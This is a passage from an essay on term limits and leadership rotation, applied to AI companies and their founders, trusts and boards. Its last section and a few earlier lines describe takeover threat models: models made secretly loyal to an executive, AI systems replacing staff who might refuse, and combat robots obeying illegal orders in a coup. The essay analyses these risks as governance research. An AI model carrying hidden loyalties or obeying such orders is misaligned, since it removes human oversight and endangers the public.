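Research on whether rotating audit partners improves audits is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese companies and found that auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using data from the American audit regulator, found that audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed, so a new partner brought little benefit. They also found signs that firms worked to limit disruption around the change.

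The Chinese result goes against Hamilton's prediction about motive. Expecting a successor to go through the files gives a partner a reason to be more careful in the last year, but only if the successor can understand them.

### Do leaders behave worse in their last term?

Governors provide a more direct test, because some can run again and others cannot. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) studied American governors from 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again. They concluded that, in states with term limits, this produced a cycle that lowered incomes during last terms. But when they extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect on taxes and spending had faded.

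Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, explain why. Governors in their last term have less reason to work hard, but those who have already won re-election are more likely to be good at the job. Early in the period, most governors who could not run again were in their only permitted term, so voters had not had a chance to reject them. As states began to allow two terms, a growing share of last-term governors had won re-election.

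A simplified version of their model shows how the two effects work. Suppose half of all candidates are competent. A competent governor who works hard always gets a good result, and one who makes little effort gets a good result 60% of the time. An incompetent governor never gets one. Voters re-elect only governors who got a good result, and the prospect of another term is worth the effort.

| Governor | Chance of being competent | Works hard if competent? | Chance of a good result |
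|---|---|---|---|
| In the only term allowed | 50% | No | 30% |
| In the first of two terms | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| In the second and last term | 100% | No | 60% |
| In a second term with no limit | 100% | Yes | 100% |

Governors limited to one term and governors in the first of two allowed terms are equally likely to be competent, so comparing them shows the effect of accountability. Governors in their second and last term cannot run again either, so comparing them with governors limited to one term shows the effect of competence.

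Alt and colleagues made the same comparisons with data from 1950 to 2000 for fourteen states that had moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. Economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points higher under first-term governors who could run again than under those who could not, a difference of about a quarter of the average growth rate. Taxes and spending per person were 3% to 5% lower. Second-term governors who could not run again also taxed and spent 3% to 5% less than first-term governors who could not, but their advantage in growth was not statistically clear in the main analysis. Borrowing costs were 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points lower for both groups' states.

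Fowler (2024), in *Term Limits*, a guide to the research, points out that people disagree about whether lower taxes and spending are good, so growth and borrowing costs are better measures of performance. The length of terms can matter as well as the number of terms. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians’ Term Length*, found that state spending and revenue fell when governors' terms went from two years to four, but people can also disagree about whether that was an improvement.

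The comparison between governors cannot show whether second-term governors did better because voters had removed the bad ones or because the rest had learned on the job. If they had learned on the job, then training new AI leaders and having them work beside their predecessors for a while could replace some of what a term limit takes away. These measures would help much less if the difference came from voters' selection, because the replacement is likely to be less able.

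Audits in Brazil measured misconduct more directly. Mayors there have been able to serve two consecutive terms since a constitutional change in 1997, and in 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities used its money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2010) used the audits to estimate the share of federal money lost between 2001 and 2004 to rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated bills. The share was 27% lower under first-term mayors, who could run again, than under second-term mayors, who could not. For a municipality that received the average $2 million in federal money, the difference was about $55,000.

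Ferraz and Finan found that second-term mayors stole more than first-term mayors who had just as much political experience. They made this comparison to test whether second-term mayors stole more because they had had longer to learn how. The difference also remained when they compared places where the incumbent had barely won re-election with places where the incumbent had barely lost.

The gap nearly disappeared in municipalities that had local media or a public prosecutor. This suggests that outside scrutiny can replace much of the restraint lost when a term limit removes the hope of re-election. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. A single audit therefore helps, but it is a weak substitute for the hope of re-election.

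State legislators also do less work in their last permitted term. Fowler describes research that compared the same people before and during that term and found modest changes. They sponsored about 6% fewer bills, did less committee work and missed roughly 13% of votes instead of 10%.

Fowler concludes that term limits probably leave voters worse off, and asks whether a company would do better if it had to fire a successful chief executive at the end of the year. An article from the Cato Institute argues that political scientists are hostile to term limits partly because their profession promoted full-time, professional legislatures. That may affect how they interpret the evidence, but it does not account for the results of the Brazilian audits.

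### Changing leaders in an emergency

Hamilton thought that changing leaders in an emergency would always do harm, even if the successor were just as able. This is the hardest of his arguments to test, because nobody can know how the same war would have gone under a different leader. Britain is a counterexample. It replaced its prime minister in December 1916 and again in May 1940, as Germany invaded the Low Countries, and few historians think it should have kept Neville Chamberlain. But Chamberlain had lost the confidence of his colleagues and parliament, whereas a term limit would remove a leader on a fixed date even if they were still trusted.

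An AI developer could face a similar moment if someone stole its most capable model or if a system began acting in ways its operators did not understand. Whoever was in charge would need to know which machines to shut down and whom to call. Staggered terms would keep some experienced colleagues in place, and a former leader could advise without the power to decide.

An emergency exception to term limits would be risky in AI. A developer that believes it is in a race can describe almost any year as the critical one, and the next model will usually be more powerful than the last. Rome could restore its limits after Hannibal's war because the war ended, but the competition in AI may not end, so a leader allowed to stay until it does might never have to leave.

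### When a limit helps voters anyway

Around 70% of Americans told pollsters in 2009 that they favoured term limits, yet voters usually re-elect incumbents. Elhauge, in *Are Term Limits Undemocratic?* (1997), argues that voters can consistently do both. A district that votes out a senior legislator loses influence to districts that keep theirs, so each district may want all the veterans gone but have no reason to remove its own first. The problem with executives is different because a well-known president or governor can discourage good rivals from running, and voters then never see the candidate they would have preferred.

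AI developers may face a problem similar to the districts'. A company that replaced a capable leader on a fixed date while its rivals kept theirs might fall behind, even if all the companies would accept a rule that applied to everyone.

*Term Limits and Bargaining Power in Electoral Competition* (Gieczewski, 2021) models when term limits help. In the model, voters care about both a politician's ability and policy. An able politician who wants policies that voters dislike can pursue some of them and still win, as long as voters would be no better off with the weaker rival. The more voters would lose by choosing the rival, the further the able politician can depart from the policies they want.

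Term limits reduce what voters have to lose. Let the two candidates' abilities be θ₁ and θ₂, with θ₁ the higher, and let δ be the weight voters give to each term compared with the one before it. If everyone can serve only one term, choosing the weaker candidate costs voters at most

θ₁ − θ₂.

Without limits, a weak winner might stay for a long time, so the cost could be as high as

(θ₁ − θ₂) / (1 − δ).

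If the candidates' abilities are 7 and 5 and δ is 0.8, voters could lose at most 2 with a one-term limit and 10 without a limit. The stronger candidate can therefore demand up to five times as much from them when there is no limit.

Limits also remove able politicians who share voters' aims. Gieczewski finds that a one-term limit is best if politicians' aims conflict with voters' more than half the time, and no limit is best if they conflict less often. This result covers rules that give incumbents the same chance of being allowed to run again after every term, from never (a one-term limit) to always (no limit). Limits become more valuable if strong incumbents deter challengers, but they can backfire if running demands so much that good candidates no longer think a short time in office is worth it.

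The model assumes that politicians keep their promises even in their last term, so it leaves out the misconduct that Ferraz and Finan measured. *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* (Smart and Sturm, 2013) considers how limits change behaviour and still finds a case for a two-term limit. Politicians who badly want to stay in office may hide unpopular aims. A limit makes holding office less valuable, so more politicians act on their real preferences in their first term, and voters can then remove those whose aims they reject.

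Gieczewski's argument applies well to a company that believes only one person can run it. A board has little power to refuse its chief executive if it expects a staff revolt like the one over Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI. Regular changes of leader would give the board evidence that other people can do the job, and might make it easier to say no to the current leader.

### Who could refuse an AI leader another term?

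A term limit removes a useful incentive only if someone could otherwise have rewarded good behaviour with reappointment. Page and Brin can re-elect themselves to Alphabet's board, so limiting their terms would barely reduce their accountability to the public. A chief executive who answers to an independent board has more reason to perform well, but only by the board's standards, and the board may want faster growth. An official whom a president can dismiss at any time has a similar incentive to please the president. A Brazilian mayor seeks another term from the town's voters, but none of these leaders seeks one from everyone the AI system affects.

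A leader's last term could bring worse temptations in AI than in local government. A dishonest mayor usually stops taking money after leaving office, but executives who copied a model or made it secretly loyal to themselves would keep the benefit after they left. Even an honest leader might rush a training run to launch the model before leaving, or neglect safety research that would take ten years and bring credit to a successor.

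The evidence from Brazil and from company audits suggests how to limit these risks. Outside inspectors could examine the systems well before the leader leaves, while inspectors can still question the people involved, and the successor could go through the same records afterwards. Both would need enough technical skill to recognise a problem. Auditors chosen by lot, as in Athens, would probably not find a hidden loyalty.

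### Which decisions about AI need long experience?

Running an AI company involves judging both how large a risk is and whether it is worth taking. Suppose testers find that a new model gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen in three of every thousand attempts. Specialists have to judge whether the tests resembled real use, whether a determined person could raise that figure and whether a filter would stop them. Someone must also decide whether the model's medical uses justify the remaining risk. Ten years of training models does not obviously make a person better at that decision, and it could make them worse if their wealth or reputation depends on a launch.

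Rotation best suits the roles that decide what advanced AI is for and how much risk is acceptable. Much of the technical work should stay with people who have done it for years, similar to how Athens let voters re-elect good generals.

The division is hard to maintain. Deciding how many tests are enough takes both technical knowledge and a view about how much risk to accept. The people who prepare a decision can also shape it. Whoever briefed Frazier's proposed citizens' council, for example, would have considerable influence over what it chose. If staff present a choice between releasing the model now and waiting a year, a newcomer may not think to ask about releasing it only to hospitals. Learning what to ask takes time, though probably months or a few years rather than a whole career.

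If only the people at the top rotated, influence would probably shift to the executives, researchers and security staff who stayed, just as it shifted from state legislatures to governors and civil servants. Some of those people already have control through their operational access, and for them the audit rule is a better guide than the Greens' rule. A company could replace its security chief every few years, with a handover and a period before the outgoing chief could return. It would lose little expertise as long as it had enough qualified people to choose from.

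### Could AI advisers replace experience?

An AI adviser could make newcomers less dependent on the staff. It could explain a test report in plain language, find out why a predecessor rejected a similar plan and check an executive's claims against the company's records. Newcomers could ask it basic questions without embarrassment. Part of the experience that Hamilton feared losing would then stay available to the next leader. Other parts would be harder to pass on, such as knowing which colleague tends to exaggerate.

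But someone has to choose the adviser, write its standing instructions and decide which records it can read. That person could influence every decision without lying, for example by having the adviser put the benefits of a launch first and the risks in the last paragraph. Newcomers would be the least likely to notice, because noticing takes the expertise the adviser is supposed to replace. If each new group of leaders inherited the same adviser, whoever configured it could become more powerful than any of those leaders. In an AI company, that person might well be an executive the leaders were meant to supervise.

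Leaders could reduce this danger by using several AI advisers from different developers. They could put the same question to each one separately, and test them with questions that an outside specialist had already answered. If the advisers disagreed, the leaders would know to look more closely. Agreement would be less informative, because systems trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and all of them would depend on records kept by the company's staff, which might leave out failed tests.

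Leaders who rotate would need a few human specialists who do not work for the company and can inspect its systems directly. Those specialists would need fixed terms too, or they could become the permanent staff on whom each new leader depends.

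## Can founders and owners of AI companies be made to rotate?

A regulator can force a founder out of the top job, as India's central bank did in 2023, but the founder can keep the votes that decide who gets the job next. None of the leading American AI companies has announced a term limit for its founders or an expiry date for their extra votes.

### Why ownership outlasts office

A chief executive serves until the board picks someone else, and a director serves until the next election or the end of a fixed term. Shareholders have no term. They can hold their shares for life, sell them or leave them to their children, and at most companies they elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. When Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012, it warned in its prospectus that if Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company at his death, control might pass to a successor he had chosen.

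Supervoting shares let a founder do this with a small stake. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's fraction of the votes is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares has about 60% of the votes (1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87)). This is roughly Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Under the same voting rules, a founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, about 9%, for a majority.

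A term limit on the chief executive would not change these numbers. Rotating control at such a company would require one rule to end a person's time in office and another to end the extra votes. Anthropic is the best case for seeing how the two fit together, because it recently published the details and gives its founders a voting majority regardless of how many shares they own.

### Anthropic's seven founders

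Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N has the same claim on profits but no vote on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% through Class N shares. Classes F, T and E carry various voting rights but no claim on profits.

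The only Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and it belongs to Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the LLC's members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast the votes, so any four can outvote all other shareholders combined.

The founders keep their voting power even as their stake shrinks. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they have done so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic, but Founder LLC will still cast 50.1% of the general votes. Selling new shares to the public will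 not reduce its share of the vote either.

The founders' power has no fixed end date. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days, so four could leave without ending it. If the majority rule applies to whoever is left, two of the remaining three could then direct 50.1% of the votes. Most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, so the arrangement could last for decades.

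Disagreement could weaken the founders sooner. If no majority of them agrees, the LLC's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if six founders remain and split three to three on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, the LLC's votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Seven members can tie only if someone abstains, but after one departure they could tie without an abstention.

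The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the co-founders' voting control before the IPO. They were the last outsiders who could demand an end date in return. New investors bought shares knowing from the prospectus that they could not affect a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

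### The trust that elects most directors

The founders' majority elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four through the single Class T share, which has no expiry date. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, so on paper its four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if every founder objected.

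*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, and they hear about some decisions beforehand. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that the charter in force that October required Anthropic to notify the trust before actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give its directors a chance to object.

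A trust that is slow to fill seats loses much of this power. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest, so the trust's majority had in effect passed to him while the seat stayed empty.

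Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, similar to those in Athens or Venice. But Zinner reports that they can renew their terms without limit and that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that this committee includes Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president. Three trustees who agree with one another could in principle keep reappointing themselves for life.

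Founders and owners of AI companies have not rotated yet. Anthropic announced that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had left when their terms ended, and by October 2026 only one of the original five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, remained. Where trustees go when they leave matters more than how long they serve. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Paul Christiano, another of the original trustees, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. Nothing suggests that either man's plans affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please its executives, and a cooling-off period between the two posts would remove that reason.

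### Who can overrule the trust

The check on the trustees has changed since Anthropic designed the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers, describes a plan in which a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. The required majority would have grown as the technology became more powerful, making the trustees steadily harder to overrule.

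According to the 2026 prospectus, Anthropic's employees also have votes on certain limited matters through Class E shares, which the co-founders do not receive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the staff would decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees.

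Employees are in some ways a sensible choice for this, since they know the company and many would notice a trustee acting in bad faith. But the founders hire, pay and promote them. In a dispute over whether a founder should leave, employees would be choosing between their employer and part-time outsiders whom most of them have never met.

### After the founders

KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's directors will be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, with one group up for election every year. Seven directors would split into two, two and three, so no single year's elections could replace a majority.

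Companies once used staggered boards of this kind to stop hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since gone back to electing every director annually. The change would give Anthropic's directors longer terms than directors at companies with yearly elections. Under Delaware law, shareholders can usually remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Staggered terms preserve experience, but without a cap they can protect directors from removal and never require them to leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, because it would keep its four seats while the founders' votes disappeared.

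| Position at Anthropic | Normal term | What ends the power | Cap on total service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder voting through the LLC | None | Fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days | None |
| Trustee | One year, renewable | The other trustees choose someone else | None |
| Director | Three years once the founders' share is gone | Whoever elects the seat chooses someone else | None reported |

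### OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

OpenAI's structure is the closest to Anthropic's, because a body without shareholders oversees the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every company director. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they partly supervise themselves. One exception is Zico Kolter, who serves only on the foundation's board and chairs the committee that can halt a model's release.

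| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Source of that power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | A special share |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | A right to appoint and remove all directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Supervoting shares |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voting together | Supervoting shares |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Supervoting shares |

At Meta and at SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, the person who runs the company also controls the shareholder vote, so he elects the board that could remove him. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly voted by large majorities for one vote per share, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated the proposal every time.

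Three of these companies would need a rule about supervoting shares, OpenAI would need one about trustees and nonprofit directors, and Anthropic would need both.

### How OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a dismissal

OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company voted him out. Altman owned no supervoting shares, and neither Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, nor any other investor had a seat on the board.

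Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its ability to hire OpenAI's staff was more useful than a vote. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, it offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and it already had the computers and the rights to use OpenAI's technology. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell some of their shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

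The board meanwhile appointed two interim chief executives and never convincingly explained the dismissal to staff. After four days it agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal.

A term limit would have avoided some of this. Everyone would have known the departure date for years, and the board would have had time to prepare a successor. Employees could have sold their shares before or after the handover. But a scheduled departure would not have stopped Microsoft from offering him a laboratory, and staff who believed only he could lead them could still have followed him there.

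Anthropic's investors have comparable leverage. Most of its large corporate shareholders hold stock without general voting rights, but several also supply its chips and computing power. Zinner describes contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent, but notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Four trust-elected directors could find it hard to ignore a supplier that wanted a founder to stay.

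### Huawei's rotating chairs

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also makes AI chips and models, has rotated its top job since 2012. At first, three senior executives took turns as chief executive, for six months each. Since 2018, three deputy chairs have taken turns as chair. The rotating chair leads the board and its executive committee. The other two stay on the board, so each gets the role back a year after handing it over.

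Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei in 1987, has not been part of the rotation. He owns about 1% of the company and an employee shareholding body owns almost all the rest, but he can veto certain major decisions. Ren told journalists in 2019 that the veto had been due to lapse. He said the company kept it because Britain's vote to leave the European Union had shown the danger of deciding large questions by simple majority. He also said he had never used it.

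An executive who expects Ren to veto a plan will probably not bring it to the board, so the lack of recorded vetoes is weak evidence about his influence. The rotation has given several people experience of the top job and made the company less dependent on any one of them, which has probably done some good. But the same few executives have held the position repeatedly, and in 2023 Ren's daughter, Meng Wanzhou, took her first turn. Huawei has rotated a title among a small group, much as the Venetian Council of Ten changed its heads every month, while the founder's position has not rotated.

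An AI company could easily copy this. Three executives could take turns as chief executive of Meta, for example, while Zuckerberg kept his controlling shares. A limit has to cover vetoes and special voting rights, as well as titles, to rotate control.

### Why no company wants to go first

Even a board that was free to replace its leader and favored regular changes might hesitate to act before other companies did. Voters face the same problem in Elhauge's argument, because they want every veteran legislator gone but lose influence if they retire their own first.

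In 1991, Washington State's voters rejected a ballot measure that would have limited the terms of the state's members of Congress. Opponents had warned that Washington would lose the influence of Tom Foley, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, while California kept its long-serving members. A year later, voters passed a version whose limits on members of Congress would start only after nine other states had adopted their own. The Supreme Court struck down all such state limits on Congress in 1995, so nobody found out how well that condition would have worked.

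AI companies compete for staff, computing power and investment, and a famous founder helps attract all three. Suppose two rivals value the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better for the company choosing.

| | Rival keeps its leader | Rival replaces its leader |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its leader | 5 | 8 |
| Company replaces its leader | 2 | 6 |

A company does better by keeping its leader, whatever its rival does. But each company gets a payoff of 6 if both replace their leaders, compared with 5 if both keep them. The payoff of 6 is based on the assumption that boards gain something from regular changes of leader, such as proof that other people can run the company.

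The comparison with legislatures holds for only part of what a leader contributes. If a founder is valuable because investors prefer one famous name to another, the loss disappears when every company changes leaders together. But everyone loses when a founder who is unusually good at keeping dangerous models secure leaves, even if rival founders leave too. The dilemma also doesn't arise when the founder is the company's controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects him from being replaced by its board, whether or not Alphabet changes leaders first.

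Boards and trusts that do face the dilemma could use a trigger like Washington's. For example, Anthropic's charter might limit its chief executive to eight years, with the limit taking effect only once OpenAI and Google had adopted similar ones. Companies give up little by promising this, and their responses would show which of them object to the limit itself and which only fear adopting it alone. A competition lawyer would still need to approve the arrangement, since rivals can break antitrust law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. One large developer that refused, perhaps in another country, could also keep the limits from ever taking effect.

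### Company charters and sunset clauses

A company needs only the approval of its board and shareholders to write a term limit for founders into its charter. The best time is before the founders have secured a voting majority, because afterwards they can refuse. The limit also needs protection from founders who might later repeal it. Anthropic's charter already has this kind of protection for its Class T share. According to loops, turning that share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shares. A founder's term limit could be protected in the same way, with the trust or the employees holding a veto over its removal.

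Supervoting shares can carry a sunset clause that turns them into ordinary shares. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported on 157 companies that had gone public with more than one class of shares over the previous fifteen years. In 71 of them the extra votes had an end date or condition, and in the other 86 they could last forever. The two groups had similar valuations soon after going public, but seven years on, the companies with perpetual extra votes were worth substantially less than the others relative to their assets.

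Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found a similar pattern in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*. Investors at first valued companies with unequal votes more highly than comparable companies, but the advantage faded over the next six to nine years. This fits the more favourable figures that Lichtenberg quotes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, in which technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. A founder's control may be valuable early on but become a burden as the company ages and the founder's skills become outdated.

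None of these studies assigned sunset clauses at random, and founders who accept one may run better companies for other reasons. The studies also measure shareholder gains, and a company can enrich its shareholders while harming everyone else. They support an end date as good practice for investors, but they don't test whether it makes AI safer.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that founders often sell shares over time while keeping control, so they bear less and less of the losses from their own mistakes. They propose that founders' control end after a fixed period unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend it. This problem would apply to Anthropic's founders, who would own about 2% of the company after their donations. Anthropic could reply that it wants leaders who care less about the share price, and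 its prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That reply explains why profit might not tempt the founders, but it doesn't justify having the same seven people as stewards in 2050.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, recommends a sunset of seven years or less. Seven years is a long time in AI, since Anthropic went public less than six years after its founding.

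### Rules for listed companies

Stock exchanges could require sunset clauses from every company that wants to list its shares. In 2018 the Council asked both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to do this, and neither did. From the 1920s to the 1980s, the New York exchange generally refused to list companies with unequal votes, but it dropped the policy when it began losing business to rivals that accepted such companies. In 1988 the SEC tried to impose a common rule to stop companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. A federal court struck it down two years later, holding that Congress had not given the SEC power over how companies distribute votes.

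Hong Kong has gone further. Since 2018 it has allowed supervoting shares, but only for directors, and the extra votes lapse when the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares. A founder there cannot leave the board and keep control, which closes the gap that Page and Brin would use if Alphabet set a term limit only for its chief executive. The rule does not affect a founder who stays on the board, so it would work best with a limit on how long directors can serve.

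Such rules can be short-lived. In 2021 Britain opened the premium segment of its stock market to companies with supervoting shares, provided the extra votes expired after five years. In 2024 it dropped the time limit for individual holders, hoping to attract more technology companies. Exchanges compete for listings as AI companies compete for talent, so Elhauge's problem applies to exchanges too. Listing rules also don't affect companies that stay private.

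### Licences and statutes

India provides the clearest case of a regulator imposing a term limit on a founder. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ruled that nobody could run a private bank for more than fifteen years. For chief executives who were also founders or major shareholders, the limit was twelve years, which the Reserve Bank could extend to fifteen. Uday Kotak, who founded Kotak Mahindra Bank and had led it since it received its licence in 2003, had to step down by the end of 2023. He resigned four months early, and an outsider took over the following January.

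Kotak kept roughly a quarter of the shares and stayed on the board as a non-executive director. But Indian law caps any one shareholder's votes in a bank at 26%, so he could not outvote everyone else. The term limit worked reasonably well because this cap was already in place. Kotak complied without a court case or shareholder revolt because a bank cannot operate unless the central bank approves its chief executive.

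A government that required a licence to train or sell the most capable AI models could set similar conditions. It could refuse to renew a licence if the same person had led the company for more than ten years, or if one person held more than a fixed share of the votes. Unlike a listing rule, these conditions would apply to private companies. But the government would have to be willing to shut down an important company that disobeyed, and it might not be willing if it depended on that company's models for defence.

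Legislatures can write term limits into company law. India's Companies Act allows independent directors two consecutive terms of up to five years each, followed by a three-year cooling-off period. A similar law could in principle cover directors and chief executives of AI companies, or the trustees who elect them. In the United States the law would probably have to be federal, because a company can change the state where it is incorporated. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, shortly after a Delaware court cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. A national law would still let foreign developers keep their leaders, and domestic companies would certainly use this to argue against it.

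### Is ending a founder's votes a violation of property rights?

Founders can object that the votes belong to them. They built the company and bargained for control when they took outside money, and later shareholders knew the terms and paid a price that reflected them. A law that cancels those votes takes away part of what the founders own, and future founders may hesitate to start companies that the state can remove from their control. The Anthropic founders could add that investors chose to buy shares with almost no influence in general votes, and did so in very large numbers.

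Investors agreed to the founders' control, but people who own no shares and live with the effects of the company's AI models never did, and the investors had no right to agree for them. This is a reason for the law to intervene when a company's decisions heavily affect the public, even if every shareholder is content.

Ending founders' extra votes also deprives them of much less than taking their shares would. A founder whose supervoting shares become ordinary ones still owns the same fraction of the company and receives the same profits. The Class F share has no claim on profits, so cancelling it would not reduce any founder's income. Control is itself worth money, since buyers often pay more for shares that carry it. A legislature could compensate founders for losing it or give them several years' notice. American courts deciding whether a regulation has taken property look at its economic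 impact and at what the owner could reasonably have expected. A rule that applied only to shares issued after it passed would be the safest legally, but it would not affect the extra votes today's founders already hold.

Governments already restrict control of businesses they consider dangerous or essential. India, for example, caps shareholders' voting rights in banks. In the United States, a 1935 law forced owners to break up sprawling electricity and gas groups, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1946. Founders who say their own technology could endanger humanity have a weak case for being supervised less than a power company.

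The more worrying version of the objection is that officials could abuse their power to enforce the limit. If a minister can decide that a founder's time is up, or grant an extension, the founder has a reason to do the minister favours. India's central bank kept some of this discretion when it allowed itself to extend a founder's twelve years to fifteen. A fixed limit with no exceptions would give officials much less to offer founders in return for favours. But a president who controlled the licensing body could still use it to remove a critic while ignoring a friend who had served just as long. A founder's property rights would then be one of the few protections left, which is a good reason for courts, not ministers, to apply the limit.

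## Could the first holder of advanced AI make later turns meaningless?

The first person to control very advanced AI could make later turns meaningless by arranging for the systems to keep obeying them, or pursuing their aims, after they left office. There is no known case of this, and the AI systems of 2026 probably could not sustain it. A term limit would prevent it only if the person's term ended before they finished making these arrangements and someone could still force them to leave.

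### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group might take power. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. If many people had such systems, they could keep each other in check, so the danger arises when only a few people have them.

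The number of leading developers could fall, because training keeps getting more expensive and governments may merge projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each developer. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they might never release one that could design weapons. Ordinary staff might lose access too. Meanwhile, a chief executive or a president might insist on using the system unmonitored for the sake of productivity or national security, and few employees could stop them.

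A holder with exclusive access could then replace staff. An engineer ordered to tamper with a model might refuse or tell a journalist. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this point, but the system will still obey a later instruction to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive unless a law forbids it.

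Armies might also replace soldiers with robots. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In another of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurriedly buys combat robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. Some of the robots might then follow an illegal order from the head of state. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

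In the earlier example, a president who overstayed would fall if sixty of a hundred senior people refused to cooperate. If loyal AI systems did the work of fifty, the president would stay in power even if the other fifty all refused. The president could later replace those fifty as well, including any who had helped.

### How an early lead could grow

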